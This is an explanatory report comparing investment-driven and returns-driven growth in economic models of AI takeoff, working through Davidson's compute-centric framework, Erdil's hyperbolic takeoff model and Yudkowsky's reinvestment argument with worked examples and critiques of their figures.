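# Investment-driven and returns-driven growth in models of AI takeoff, and which one governs the period before takeoff

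## What the two growth models claim

Economists and forecasters use models of AI takeoff to estimate how fast AI will improve as it takes over work that people now do. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it and more. The *pre-takeoff period* is the years before AI itself contributes most of the growth in AI capability. Forecasters disagree about what makes the inputs to AI research grow. In *investment-driven growth*, the inputs grow because people decide to spend more on chips, training runs and researchers. In *returns-driven growth*, they grow because earlier AI progress supplies them, as labour, better software or income.

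*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a 5% threshold might be met by a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

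The 20% and 100% thresholds measure what AI could do, and its actual use may lag well behind. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that capabilities will go from 20% to 100% in about three years, while deployment will take about ten to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, provided that developers can align the AI with human intentions. The pre-takeoff period also need not end at the 20% threshold, because Davidson thinks AI research is easier to automate than most work. AI might already do 40% of research tasks by the time it could do 20% of other tasks.

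### Inputs, outputs and the rate of exchange

Both growth models need a measure of progress. The usual one is *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Engineers count physical computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The measure treats better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable, a convenient simplification that is probably not quite right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster for very large training runs (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold). If so, some of the apparent gain from better software depends on having enough chips for large runs.

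The models measure input as *cumulative research input*, which is all the research effort spent on a technology so far. Economists use this running total because ideas tend to get harder to find. The models tie proportional progress to proportional growth of the total, and a year of work that doubles a young field's total adds little to an old field's.

*Returns to research*, written r, connect the two. They are the number of times the output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If S is the level of software and C the cumulative input, both set to 1 at the start, then

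S = C^r, and so growth rate of S = r × growth rate of C.

Davidson's fit to historical data gives r of about 1.25 for AI software and about 5 for the computation a dollar buys. He calls the spending data behind the software figure shaky, and other researchers' estimates vary a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues define the return to research slightly differently, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of current research effort, whereas Davidson uses cumulative effort. The definitions agree while effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as annual effort. After a sudden change in budgets, they give different values, sometimes for years.

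Some forecasts do without research inputs altogether. In Bio Anchors, the earlier Open Philanthropy framework on which Davidson built, algorithms and hardware improve at a steady exponential rate, whatever anyone spends on improving them. *Exponential growth* has a constant rate, so every doubling takes the same time. *Hyperbolic growth* has a rate that rises with the level reached, so each doubling is quicker than the last. One equation covers both:

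dx/dt = k·x^(1+B).

If B is zero, x grows exponentially. If B is positive, each doubling takes a fixed fraction as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years and x diverges on a definite date. Ege Erdil's essay *hyperbolic takeoff* uses this equation for the phase in which AI output has replaced human effort.

The date of divergence follows from the equation and is a poor forecast of any physical event. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They define a weaker condition, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This acceleration can still be temporary, in which case they call it a growth spurt. For example, if a chip's low-level code already reaches 50%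 of the possible efficiency, AI researchers can double its efficiency once and then have to look elsewhere for gains.

### Three meanings of "returns"

The name "returns-driven" invites a misunderstanding, because writers on AI growth use "returns" for at least three different things.

The returns to research, r, measure how much a technology improves for a given amount of effort, and they are the same whether people or machines supply that effort. A field with high returns can still stagnate if nobody adds to the effort.

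AI can also be used as research labour. In what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to algorithms. They measure the loop's strength as the product of three terms: the return to research (r), how strongly effective research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If the product exceeds one, the loop accelerates without outside help. People probably confuse r with the loop because r is one of its terms. But a high r does little if AI cannot yet do research, since effective research effort then barely responds to AI capability.

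The final sense is commercial. A firm sells access to its AI, buys chips with the revenue and trains a better AI. This can work even if AI contributes nothing to research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, similarly distinguish machines that replicate themselves through production from machines that improve themselves through research. In their review, fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically on its own, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the research loop and the money loop in one model. Growth in that model becomes explosive if the loops' combined strength overcomes diminishing returns to ideas, so reinvested income can make growth explosive even when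 the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

Growth funded by outside investors is hard to classify. An impressive demonstration attracts money that buys chips, so earlier AI progress did in some sense cause the new input. But the investors supplied the money from wealth earned elsewhere, and they can stop. Davidson mentions both reinvested revenue and demonstrations that draw in outside capital as reasons for spending to rise, but he models neither in detail. A reasonable test, based on the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, is whether the inputs would keep growing if outsiders stopped adding more each year. By this test, chips bought from revenue count as self-sustaining, while chips bought with venture capital belong under investment-driven growth, however good the demonstration was. The distinction matters in practice because Cunningham and colleagues find that AI laboratories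 finance their spending largely from outside investment.

"Recursive self-improvement", the older name for AI improving AI, is also used inconsistently. Two of the paper's co-authors described the conflicting uses in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no humans. The co-authors gave up on it as a technical term and asked instead how strong the feedback is.

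### Same returns, different source of inputs

Both growth models include returns to research through the equation S = C^r, and r can have the same value in both. The models differ in what makes C grow.

In the investment-driven model, budgets determine how fast C grows. AI may become very capable without affecting the pace of research, because nobody uses it for research. Davidson describes his investment-only calculation as the takeoff that would occur if people used the new AIs only for demonstrations.

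In the returns-driven model, AI does the research, and C grows in proportion to S. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains this with a population of digital researchers on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the population yields better algorithms. If the algorithms become at least twice as good, the same chips can support AIs that are twice as effective, and the population can in effect double again. If they improve less than that, each round brings a smaller gain than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise weighs the feedback from better AI researchers against the diminishing returns to software research.

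### A worked example

The comparison below starts from Davidson's numbers. He takes r = 1.25 for software and expects cumulative research spending to grow at 25% a year after "wake-up", his term for the moment when governments and firms act on the full economic value of advanced AI. He multiplies the two to find that software improves at 31% a year and doubles about every 2.2 years. The rest of the arithmetic is original to this example. All rates are continuously compounded, so 25% comes to about 28% over a full year.

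In the investment-driven case, suppose that annual research effort has grown at 25% a year for a long time. All past effort then adds up to 1/0.25, or four, years of effort at the current level. As long as budgets keep growing at the same rate, the total does too, and progress stays at 31%.

If annual spending is then frozen, each year adds one unit of research to a total that began at four, so after t years the total grows at a rate of 1/(4 + t). Four years into the freeze, that rate is 12.5%, and software improves at 1.25 × 12.5%, or about 16% a year. This is half the rate at the start of the freeze, even though annual spending has not fallen.

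The cumulative total responds just as slowly when spending growth rises. Davidson calculates that if growth in annual spending on hardware research jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total's growth takes about eight years to pass 10%.

For the returns-driven case, let AI output be the research input, and scale it so that cumulative input again starts out growing at 25% a year. Then

dC/dt = 0.25 × C^1.25, which gives C = (1 − t/16)^(−4).

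Cumulative input doubles in about 2.5 years, then 2.1, then 1.8, then 1.5. Each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes 16 years in total, at which point C diverges. The table gives the level of software in each case as a multiple of its starting level, with the current rate of progress in brackets.

| Years from start | Spending keeps growing at 25% | Spending frozen at the start | AI output is the research input |
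|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (31%) | 1 (31%) | 1 (31%) |
| 2 | 1.9 (31%) | 1.7 (21%) | 1.9 (36%) |
| 4 | 3.5 (31%) | 2.4 (16%) | 4.2 (42%) |
| 8 | 12 (31%) | 3.9 (10%) | 32 (63%) |
| 12 | 43 (31%) | 5.7 (8%) | 1,024 (125%) |

The explosive growth in the last column requires r to be above 1. With r at 1, the returns-driven model produces steady growth of 25% forever, and its curve matches the investment-driven one at every date. With r at 0.8, the growth rate of cumulative input falls by half over 20 years. Returns-driven growth can therefore be slower than investment-driven growth if investors increase their spending fast enough.

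The example also makes simplifying assumptions that speed up growth. It assumes that AI does all research from the first day, whereas in practice the automated share of research tasks starts low and rises. It also assumes that every improvement raises research productivity immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity, since someone has to evaluate, train and deploy the successor system. A long delay would lengthen every doubling time in the last column.

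Even with these advantages, returns-driven growth is hard to detect early. After two years the two growing columns differ by about 4%. After four years the rates of progress are 42% and 31%, a ratio of 1.3, and measurements of algorithmic progress are not nearly good enough to detect that difference reliably. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the full set of training methods, 3.5-fold and tenfold improvement a year. As continuous rates these are about 125% and 230%, a ratio of 1.8. The growth rates of the two columns take more than seven years to reach that ratio, and by then the returns-driven case is almost halfway to its divergence.

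A forecaster who has only the growth curve could therefore fit either model to the same few years of data. A freeze on outside spending would distinguish the models much sooner. It would cut the rate of progress by a third within two years if growth is investment-driven, but would leave the returns-driven figures in the last column of the table unchanged, because that growth doesn't depend on outside money. Without a freeze, the evidence has to come from data on who paid for the extra research and how much of the work AI did.

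## A two-phase model in which AI output replaces human spending

Ege Erdil's essay *hyperbolic takeoff* represents the difference between investment-driven and returns-driven growth as a switch from one equation to another. Erdil used revenue and investment figures for 2021 and wrote the essay for a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* lists it among the winners.

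Erdil observes that AI at the time mostly complemented AI researchers and could not replace them, so progress sped up mainly when people invested more. AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means AI that can substitute for human effort, would change this. It could search for better architectures and training procedures itself, and would also enlarge the economy that pays for AI development.

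The model measures everything as a fraction of current gross world product. Let f be the resources that people devote to improving AI, and x the output of AI systems. Before AGI,

dx/dt = k·f^(1+B),

and after it,

dx/dt = k·(x + f)^(1+B).

The constant k, which Erdil writes as r, sets the speed of the process and is unrelated to the returns to research. The exponent B is the same in both phases. Once x is much larger than f, human spending hardly matters, and the second equation reduces to the hyperbolic law dx/dt = k·x^(1+B), which Erdil uses for his main results.

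In the first phase, spending determines how much AI output rises each year. By Erdil's figures, $100 billion of investment in 2021 accompanied a $10 billion rise in annual AI revenue, from $50 billion to $60 billion. If investors had held spending at that level, revenue in the model would have risen by another $10 billion every year, and its growth rate would have fallen from 20% to 10% within five years.

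AI revenue in 2021 was already half as large as AI investment. If all of that output could have served as AI research, the second equation would have applied, and progress would have been 84% faster (1.5^1.5 is 1.84). The world stayed in the first phase because very little of that output could replace a researcher's work, not because the output was too small.

### Calibrating the speed constant

To find k, Erdil needs the level of investment and the yearly rise in AI output, which he measures by revenue. World output was near $100 trillion, so f is 0.001 and output rises by 0.0001 in a year. With B at 0.5,

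0.0001 = k × 0.001^1.5, which gives k ≈ 3.2.

Erdil rounds this to 3. An AI sector as large as the present world economy would then be growing at a continuous rate of 300% a year.

The time from AGI to divergence is

T = x(0)^(−B) / (B·k),

where x(0) is the amount of output that goes into improving AI on the day AGI arrives. Erdil first supposes that this is the whole of current world output, so x(0) is 1. Then T is 1/(0.5 × 3), or two thirds of a year, which is 8 months. Output first doubles after about 70 days. The next doubling takes 50 days and the one after that 35, since with B at 0.5 each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before.

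Erdil regards this as moderately strong evidence against takeoffs as fast as about a month, at least if AGI comes soon. The calculation makes every assumption in AGI's favor, including an overnight switch between the phases, and the result is still 8 months.

### An exponent from economic history

One year of AI data can determine only one unknown, so Erdil takes B from the history of the world economy. He argues that B has no units, so if human history had run a thousand times faster, k would be a thousand times larger but B would be the same. AI might therefore have the same exponent as humanity even if it develops much faster.

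In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted the hyperbolic equation, with random shocks and depreciation added, to estimates of gross world product. One explanation from economic theory for the acceleration is that any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger economy finds more ideas and gets more out of each one. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. His other samples, which add older data or use annual figures after 1950, give values from 0.43 to 0.63. Erdil rounds B to 0.5 and converts Roodman's speed constant into his own units, getting about 0.05. His k for AI is therefore roughly 60 times the human one.

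Erdil measures k where investment is a thousandth of world output and then applies it to an AI sector a thousand times larger, so the value of B greatly affects how much faster growth becomes over that range. The table repeats his calibration for several exponents, keeping his revenue and investment figures and his assumption that all of world output goes into AI.

| Exponent B | Where the value comes from | Speed constant k | Time from AGI to divergence |
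|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Davidson's returns to software research | 0.4 | 12.6 years |
| 0.43 | Roodman's lowest estimate | 1.9 | 14 months |
| 0.50 | Erdil's choice | 3.2 | 7.6 months |
| 0.55 | Roodman's preferred estimate | 4.5 | 5 months |
| 0.63 | Roodman's highest estimate | 7.7 | 2.5 months |

In the first row, software follows S = C^r and also supplies the research input, so it obeys the hyperbolic law with B = 1 − 1/r. Davidson's r of 1.25 gives a B of 0.2, and a B of 0.5 would need an r of 2. The comparison is a little unfair to Erdil, because his x also includes better chips and a larger economy, both of which strengthen the feedback. But it shows that the 8 months depend heavily on an exponent nobody has measured for AI.

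The historical record also supports B = 0.5 less strongly than Roodman's small standard error suggests. His model predicts faster growth than the world has had since 1960, and by his account American output per person has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. He takes this tension seriously, but he doesn't think two centuries of steady growth rule out further acceleration, because economists have no simple theory of why growth at the frontier should stay constant.

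Population gives a clearer case of an acceleration that ended. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same equation to two thousand years of population data and found that it diverged on Friday 13 November 2026, but by 2020 population growth had slowed to about 1% a year. In a discussion of Roodman's companion article, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a reader pointed out that such models stopped working because, beyond some level of income, people no longer turned economic gains into more children. Roodman acknowledges a similar weakness in his own model, which has no theory of how people would adjust their consumption and investment as growth sped up.

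Erdil's argument from units also has a gap. It shows that B stays the same if everything speeds up by the same factor, but AI probably wouldn't have such a uniform effect, since software can improve in days while mines and power stations take years to build. If the slow parts hold back the fast ones, AI's exponent could be well below humanity's.

### How much of the economy could go into AI

The 8-month figure assumes that all of world output can go into improving AI at once, which Erdil doesn't believe. Spending that much would drive up the price of the inputs, so the money would buy far less than it would at current prices. He thinks the practical limit is 10% to 20% of world output, even if people are willing to spend more.

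With x(0) at 0.1 to 0.2, divergence takes 18 to 25 months. The 8-month figure would then apply to an economy five to ten times its present size, which Erdil expected between 2060 and 2080.

Erdil also puts probability distributions on B, k, the size of the economy when AGI arrives and the share of output that goes into AI. The resulting median time from AGI to divergence is three months, and the middle half of the distribution runs from one month to one year. Metaculus quoted the three-month figure in its summary of the essay. However, in Erdil's median case, AGI arrives when the world economy is about 90 times its present size, and about 7% of output goes into AI. If AGI arrived in an economy of present size, his other median values would give a time of about two and a half years.

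When Erdil replaces his AGI arrival dates with the earlier ones that Metaculus forecasters expected, his median takeoff time rises to one year, with an interquartile range of four months to three years. In this model, a later AGI means a faster takeoff because a larger economy can devote more resources to AI.

He draws B and k independently, even though his estimate of k is right only if B is 0.5. As the table shows, a higher B implies a higher k, and both shorten the takeoff, so his range of outcomes is probably too narrow.

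### A gradual transition

Erdil also considers a smooth version of the model, which replaces the overnight switch with a weight for AI, ρ, that rises over time:

dx/dt = k·(f + x)^(ρ(1+B)) · f^((1−ρ)(1+B)).

This equation reduces to the first-phase equation when ρ is 0 and to the second-phase equation when ρ is 1. Between those values, AI output helps, but progress still depends on human effort.

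The model's behaviour changes when ρ passes 1/(1+B), which is two thirds if B is 0.5. Suppose human spending is constant and AI output is already much larger. If ρ is 0.5, a tenfold rise in AI output cuts its growth rate by 44%, so growth still depends on people spending more. If ρ is two thirds, the growth rate stays the same. If ρ is 0.9, the same tenfold rise more than doubles the growth rate. Self-sustaining growth can therefore begin while people still contribute something that AI can't replace.

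Erdil had far too little data to estimate how ρ changes over time. He tried various schedules for ρ and for human spending, and in most of his simulations AGI was visible a year or two in advance, with economic growth of 30% to 70% in the year before divergence. He was also interested in a test from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff by whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles over one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. The simulations went both ways on this. Erdil's final forecasts are

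- 95% that AGI has a big impact on economic growth years before the singularity,
- 75% that world output doubles in eight years before it doubles in two,
- 50% that it doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

The 50% fairly reflects what we can learn from the model about the years before takeoff. If ρ rises slowly, the economy passes through every intermediate growth rate. If ρ jumps, the speed constant goes straight from about 0.05 to 3, and no slow doubling comes first. Nothing in the model favors either case. Erdil admits that he has arguably ignored the most interesting question, which is how to estimate the intermediate regime, and says that information about ρ would be especially useful before AGI exists. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model addresses this gap by automating tasks gradually.

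### Errors in the investment figure

Erdil's investment figure is weak, and k is very sensitive to it. One of his sources reports total AI investment of $36 billion in 2020 and $77.5 billion in 2021. Another reports over $75 billion for AI startups alone in 2020, twice the first source's total for that year. His own estimate of spending on large models, the part of the industry most relevant to AGI, is only $1 billion to $10 billion for 2021.

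A commenter argued that even this last estimate was far too high. Erdil had assumed that developing a large model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run, which implied $100 million to $1 billion for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The commenter recalled figures of about $10 million for the final run and $20 million in total, and thought a multiplier of two or three was more sensible. Developers had stopped training full-sized models repeatedly and instead trained many tiny ones to learn how performance changes with scale, followed by one large run that used perhaps 90% of the computation.

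Erdil accepted that he should have checked his figures with this commenter, but he doubted the $20 million figure because it would pay a team of 100 people, at $200 an hour, for only about 120 days. He added that an error of a factor of three or so would make little difference.

Overstating investment would change the result considerably, because the inferred k is inversely proportional to f^1.5. If Erdil's figure is three times too high, k is about five times larger than inferred, and the time to divergence falls from 8 months to about six and a half weeks. If the true figure is a tenth of Erdil's, then f is 0.0001, k is 100, and the time to divergence is 0.02 years, or about a week.

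The one-week estimate is probably too pessimistic about Erdil's method, because it reduces investment but not revenue. His $50 billion of revenue covers AI software of every kind. A narrower definition of AI would reduce both figures, and if both fall tenfold, k rises to 10 and divergence takes about ten weeks. Redefining the industry would still change the result threefold. Erdil prefers broad totals because research in one part of a field helps the rest, but he concedes that his figures don't represent the frontier of AI research. AI spending has also changed so much since 2021 that the calibration would need new figures.

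### Processors and chip factories

Another commenter challenged the idea that AGI could keep growing by acquiring more processors. Under Amdahl's law, if 5% of a computation has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Machine learning splits across processors unusually well, but the commenter doubted that this holds at the scale Erdil had in mind.

Erdil agreed that the law applies. But his k for AI is only one or two orders of magnitude above the human value, which he took as a sign that the calibration already reflects such obstacles. He also replied that researchers can change the software to suit the hardware. For example, they largely replaced recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, with transformers, which process many positions at once.

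The second reply is better because a calibration on 2021 data can only include the obstacles that mattered at the scale of 2021, and sequential bottlenecks get worse as the number of processors grows. These bottlenecks would make B fall with scale, but Erdil holds B fixed over a thousandfold expansion.

The same commenter questioned Erdil's claim that chips are scarce mostly because making them requires human involvement. Labour accounts for only 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil replied that a small share of the cost can hide a severe bottleneck. In the standard Cobb–Douglas model of production,

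output = L^α · K^(1−α),

where L is labour and K is capital, labour always receives the share α of income, however scarce it is. With α at 0.25, ten times as much capital and the same labour gives only 5.6 times the output. Since capital also wears out, output eventually reaches a ceiling that only more labour can lift, and labour's share stays at 25% throughout. The commenter accepted this.

Erdil's reply shows that the cost data are compatible with a labour bottleneck, but it doesn't show that one exists. A factory could also be slow to expand because its machines take a long time to build, and AI labour would be less help with that.

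### Yudkowsky on reinvested cognition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an earlier treatment of the second phase in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the speed of takeoff depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which are the gains in cognitive ability that an AI gets by putting its cognitive work into more computers, faster computers or better algorithms.

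He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction sustains itself if each neutron leads to more than one further neutron on average. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly because the reaction relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrive late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So how fast a self-sustaining process grows depends on the delay before reinvestment as well as on the return.

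Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. If each improvement takes exponentially more computation, self-improvement fizzles out. If the return is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up an economy that is already growing, and for some time outside contributions to AI research matter more than any AI's work on itself. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, and it is fairly close to Erdil's smooth transition. Yudkowsky expects a return far above one and an AI that can reinvest quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

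Yudkowsky's simplest argument starts from Moore's law. If computing speed doubles in 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on the computers they are improving, the next doublings take 9 and 4.5 months, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months in total. In Erdil's terms, this is a B of 1. With a B of 0.5 and the same first doubling, the series would take about 61 months. Yudkowsky uses the example because a faster mind is easier to picture than a smarter one, and he doesn't treat the 36 months as a forecast. He thinks better algorithms will matter more than faster chips.

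Yudkowsky would probably object to the way Erdil obtains B. He argues against extending one historical growth curve to AI, because people choose different curves and get different answers. Hanson, for instance, compares AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil extends Moore's law. Yudkowsky wants a causal model of how difficult each improvement is and how much ability goes into finding it, though he concedes that such models are hard to fit to limited data. Erdil's exponent does come from data, but the data are about farms and factories rather than AI.

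Yudkowsky's point about delays also applies to the 8-month figure, because Erdil's equations include no delay. Chip factories take years to build, so an 8-month takeoff would have to depend almost entirely on better software and existing chips.

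## How spending becomes AI progress in the compute-centric framework

Erdil's equations convert a year's investment straight into AI output, with no account of what the money buys. Davidson follows the money through three channels. A developer can spend more on its largest training run, chip designers can provide more computation per dollar, and software researchers can find algorithms that need less computation. If D is the money spent on the largest run, H the computation that a dollar buys and S the efficiency of the algorithms, the run's effective compute is

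E = D × H × S,

and so growth rate of E = growth rate of D + growth rate of H + growth rate of S.

Davidson states all the growth rates as continuously compounded rates, because they add exactly only in that form. A rate of 100% multiplies a quantity by 2.7 in a year, and a rate of 28% doubles it in 2.5 years.

Takeoff time is then a distance, which Davidson calls the *effective FLOP gap*, divided by a speed, the growth rate of E. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he finds anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

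### The size of the gap

The figure of four is a compromise between conflicting comparisons. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times the effective compute of GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, which makes the gap about five orders of magnitude.

Comparisons with brains give a smaller gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text of his study, Davidson infers from research on brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain might add 4.5 IQ points. Extrapolated to a tenfold larger brain, this gives about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. A tenfold larger AI model needs about a hundred times as much training compute, so on this comparison the gap is only two orders of magnitude.

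But AI's abilities are much less even than a person's. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI may therefore automate its first 20% of tasks while still very far from automating the last ones, which would make the gap wider than the brain comparison suggests.

However, the difficulty of automating part of a job suggests a smaller gap. If handing one step to an AI means rearranging all the others, firms may automate little until AI can do nearly the whole job, and by then it may be close to doing most other jobs too. None of this evidence is strong. The time to cross the gap is roughly proportional to its size, so an error in estimating the gap matters as much as an error in the growth rates.

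### Cotra's baseline

Davidson took the three factors from Bio Anchors, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. Cotra asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone will be able to afford it. Only the second question concerns investment, and Cotra answers it by projecting the three factors forward.

In her best guess, each factor doubles about every 2.5 years, so each grows at 28% a year and effective compute grows at 84%. A factor of 10,000 is e^9.21, so crossing the gap takes 9.21/0.84, or 11 years.

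Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how Cotra estimated spending on the largest training run. Cotra assumed that it would cost $1 billion in 2025. For 2040, she started from what a company could afford. The relevant companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and market values about ten times as large, and she thought they could borrow up to half their market value. A company that expected to build a transformative AI might then spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project. She divided this by two to ten to get the cost of the final training run, and settled on $100 billion.

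Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires spending to double about every 2.3 years, which Cotra gives as two years. She expected the doublings to slow as spending approached 1% of US GDP, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Her model uses a doubling time of 2.5 years, presumably to allow for this slowdown. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. Effective compute then grows at 59% a year, and crossing the same gap takes between 15 and 16 years.

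Other forecasters expected much less spending. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024. Their later forecasts implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. Using that growth rate in Cotra's baseline would lengthen the crossing from 11 years to about 14. But Hadshar notes that the $35 million forecast was already wrong by 2023. Cotra had also become a little less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, because technology shares fell in 2022.

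### Wake-up

Davidson adds a sudden acceleration to Cotra's spending path. He estimates that the AI chip market at the time was about $20 billion a year and that spending on AI software workers was $10 billion to $100 billion. Yet he believes AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy even before it can do every cognitive task. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore assumes that governments, chip makers and investors know AI is important but act as if it were worth far less. After they "wake up" to its value, they raise investment as fast as they can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

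Davidson expects impressive demonstrations to cause wake-up, at the latest when AI is already producing the money. The Full Takeoff Model needs a definite trigger, so he sets wake-up at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He values 1% of these tasks at about $500 billion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year.

This puts wake-up before the gap starts at 20%, and Davidson's rates for the crossing all apply after wake-up. The table compares them with Cotra's. The totals for Davidson are this report's own calculations.

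| Growth per year | Bio Anchors, before the spending ceiling | Davidson, just after wake-up | Davidson, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 28% | 97% | 22% |
| Computation per dollar | 28% | 25% | 88% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Effective compute | 84% | 153% | 141% |

Davidson describes the numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

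### World chip output

Spending on the largest training run can rise because the world makes more chips or because one developer uses a larger share of them. Davidson assumes that world chip output grows 22% a year. He thinks that after wake-up, only the speed at which factories can expand will limit output, since buyers will pay for whatever they can get. He therefore counts chips rather than dollars, and leaves out the rise in chip prices that such demand would cause.

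His evidence is a set of industries that expanded under pressure:

- TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, increased its revenue at 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and at 29% from 2019 to 2021.
- Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year, though chip supply chains are much more complicated.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubles in that time, output grows at 14% to 35%.

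From these he takes three ranges (15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%) and averages their midpoints. He would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%.

The TSMC comparison is probably the most useful, but it's ambiguous. The company's capital spending was growing at 35% a year, which suggests a real expansion, but its workforce grew at only 8%. Davidson doubts that output can grow at 30% for very long without more people. TSMC could also hire experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do.

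Davidson gives little weight to the AI chip market, which was growing at about 30% a year, because factories can make more AI chips by making fewer chips of other kinds. AI chips were only about 4% of a $550 billion semiconductor industry, so this shift could continue for a long time. Sales at Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, could therefore grow for years at several times Davidson's figure of 22% without showing that it was too low. Some of that growth would come from displacing other chips, and some from higher prices.

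### The share of computation in one run

The other part of spending growth is a rise in the share of the world's computation that goes into the largest training run. This rise accounts for most of the early speed in Davidson's forecast, and it is the only part with a hard limit, since no run can use more than all the world's chips.

To find out how much larger training runs could get, Davidson commissioned an estimate from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. By these figures, the world's discrete graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations a year, or ten times that including the processors in phones and similar devices. Davidson thinks a single run could use at most about 10% of the total, for example by taking 30% of the world's computation for four months. The largest published run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10^24 operations, so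 runs could grow by three to four orders of magnitude.

He expected much of this room to disappear before wake-up. He estimated that spending on the largest run would rise 400-fold by 2030, from about $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's stock of suitable chips would grow only fivefold. That would leave one to two orders of magnitude of room in 2030, or up to three if AI reaches the start of the gap earlier.

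The speed is harder to estimate. From 2012 to 2018 the computation in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, or 210% a year. Subtracting 30% for better hardware and 30% for more chips leaves 150% for growth in the share. Davidson expected the share to grow more slowly in future, because spreading a run over many more chips creates engineering problems that are probably harder than past ones. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives two versions of his guess, 110% in the discussion of the evidence and 75% in the final sum. The 97% in the table uses the 75% rate, which multiplies the share by ten in about three years.

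If the share has a lot of room to rise and the gap is small, this channel could produce a very fast takeoff without any help from AI researchers. Davidson imagines one large actor buying most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and training a model with 100 times the computation of any before it. With this growth added to the other post-wake-up rates, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take under 11 months to cross. If developers had already raised the share as far as it could go, the same gap would take almost six years at the initial rates for hardware, software and chip output.

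### Why hardware research responds so slowly

Computation per dollar has been growing at about 25% a year, and Davidson expects that rate to rise towards 88%. He gets 88% by multiplying his guess of 17% growth in hardware research spending after wake-up by 5.2, the return to research he fitted to past data on graphics chips.

The 17% is close to several growth rates Davidson found for research in strong demand. US defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962. From 2016 to 2021, research spending grew 19% a year at Nvidia and 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but from a very small base. Davidson thinks a field as large as semiconductor research, at $70 billion a year, could hardly double in two years.

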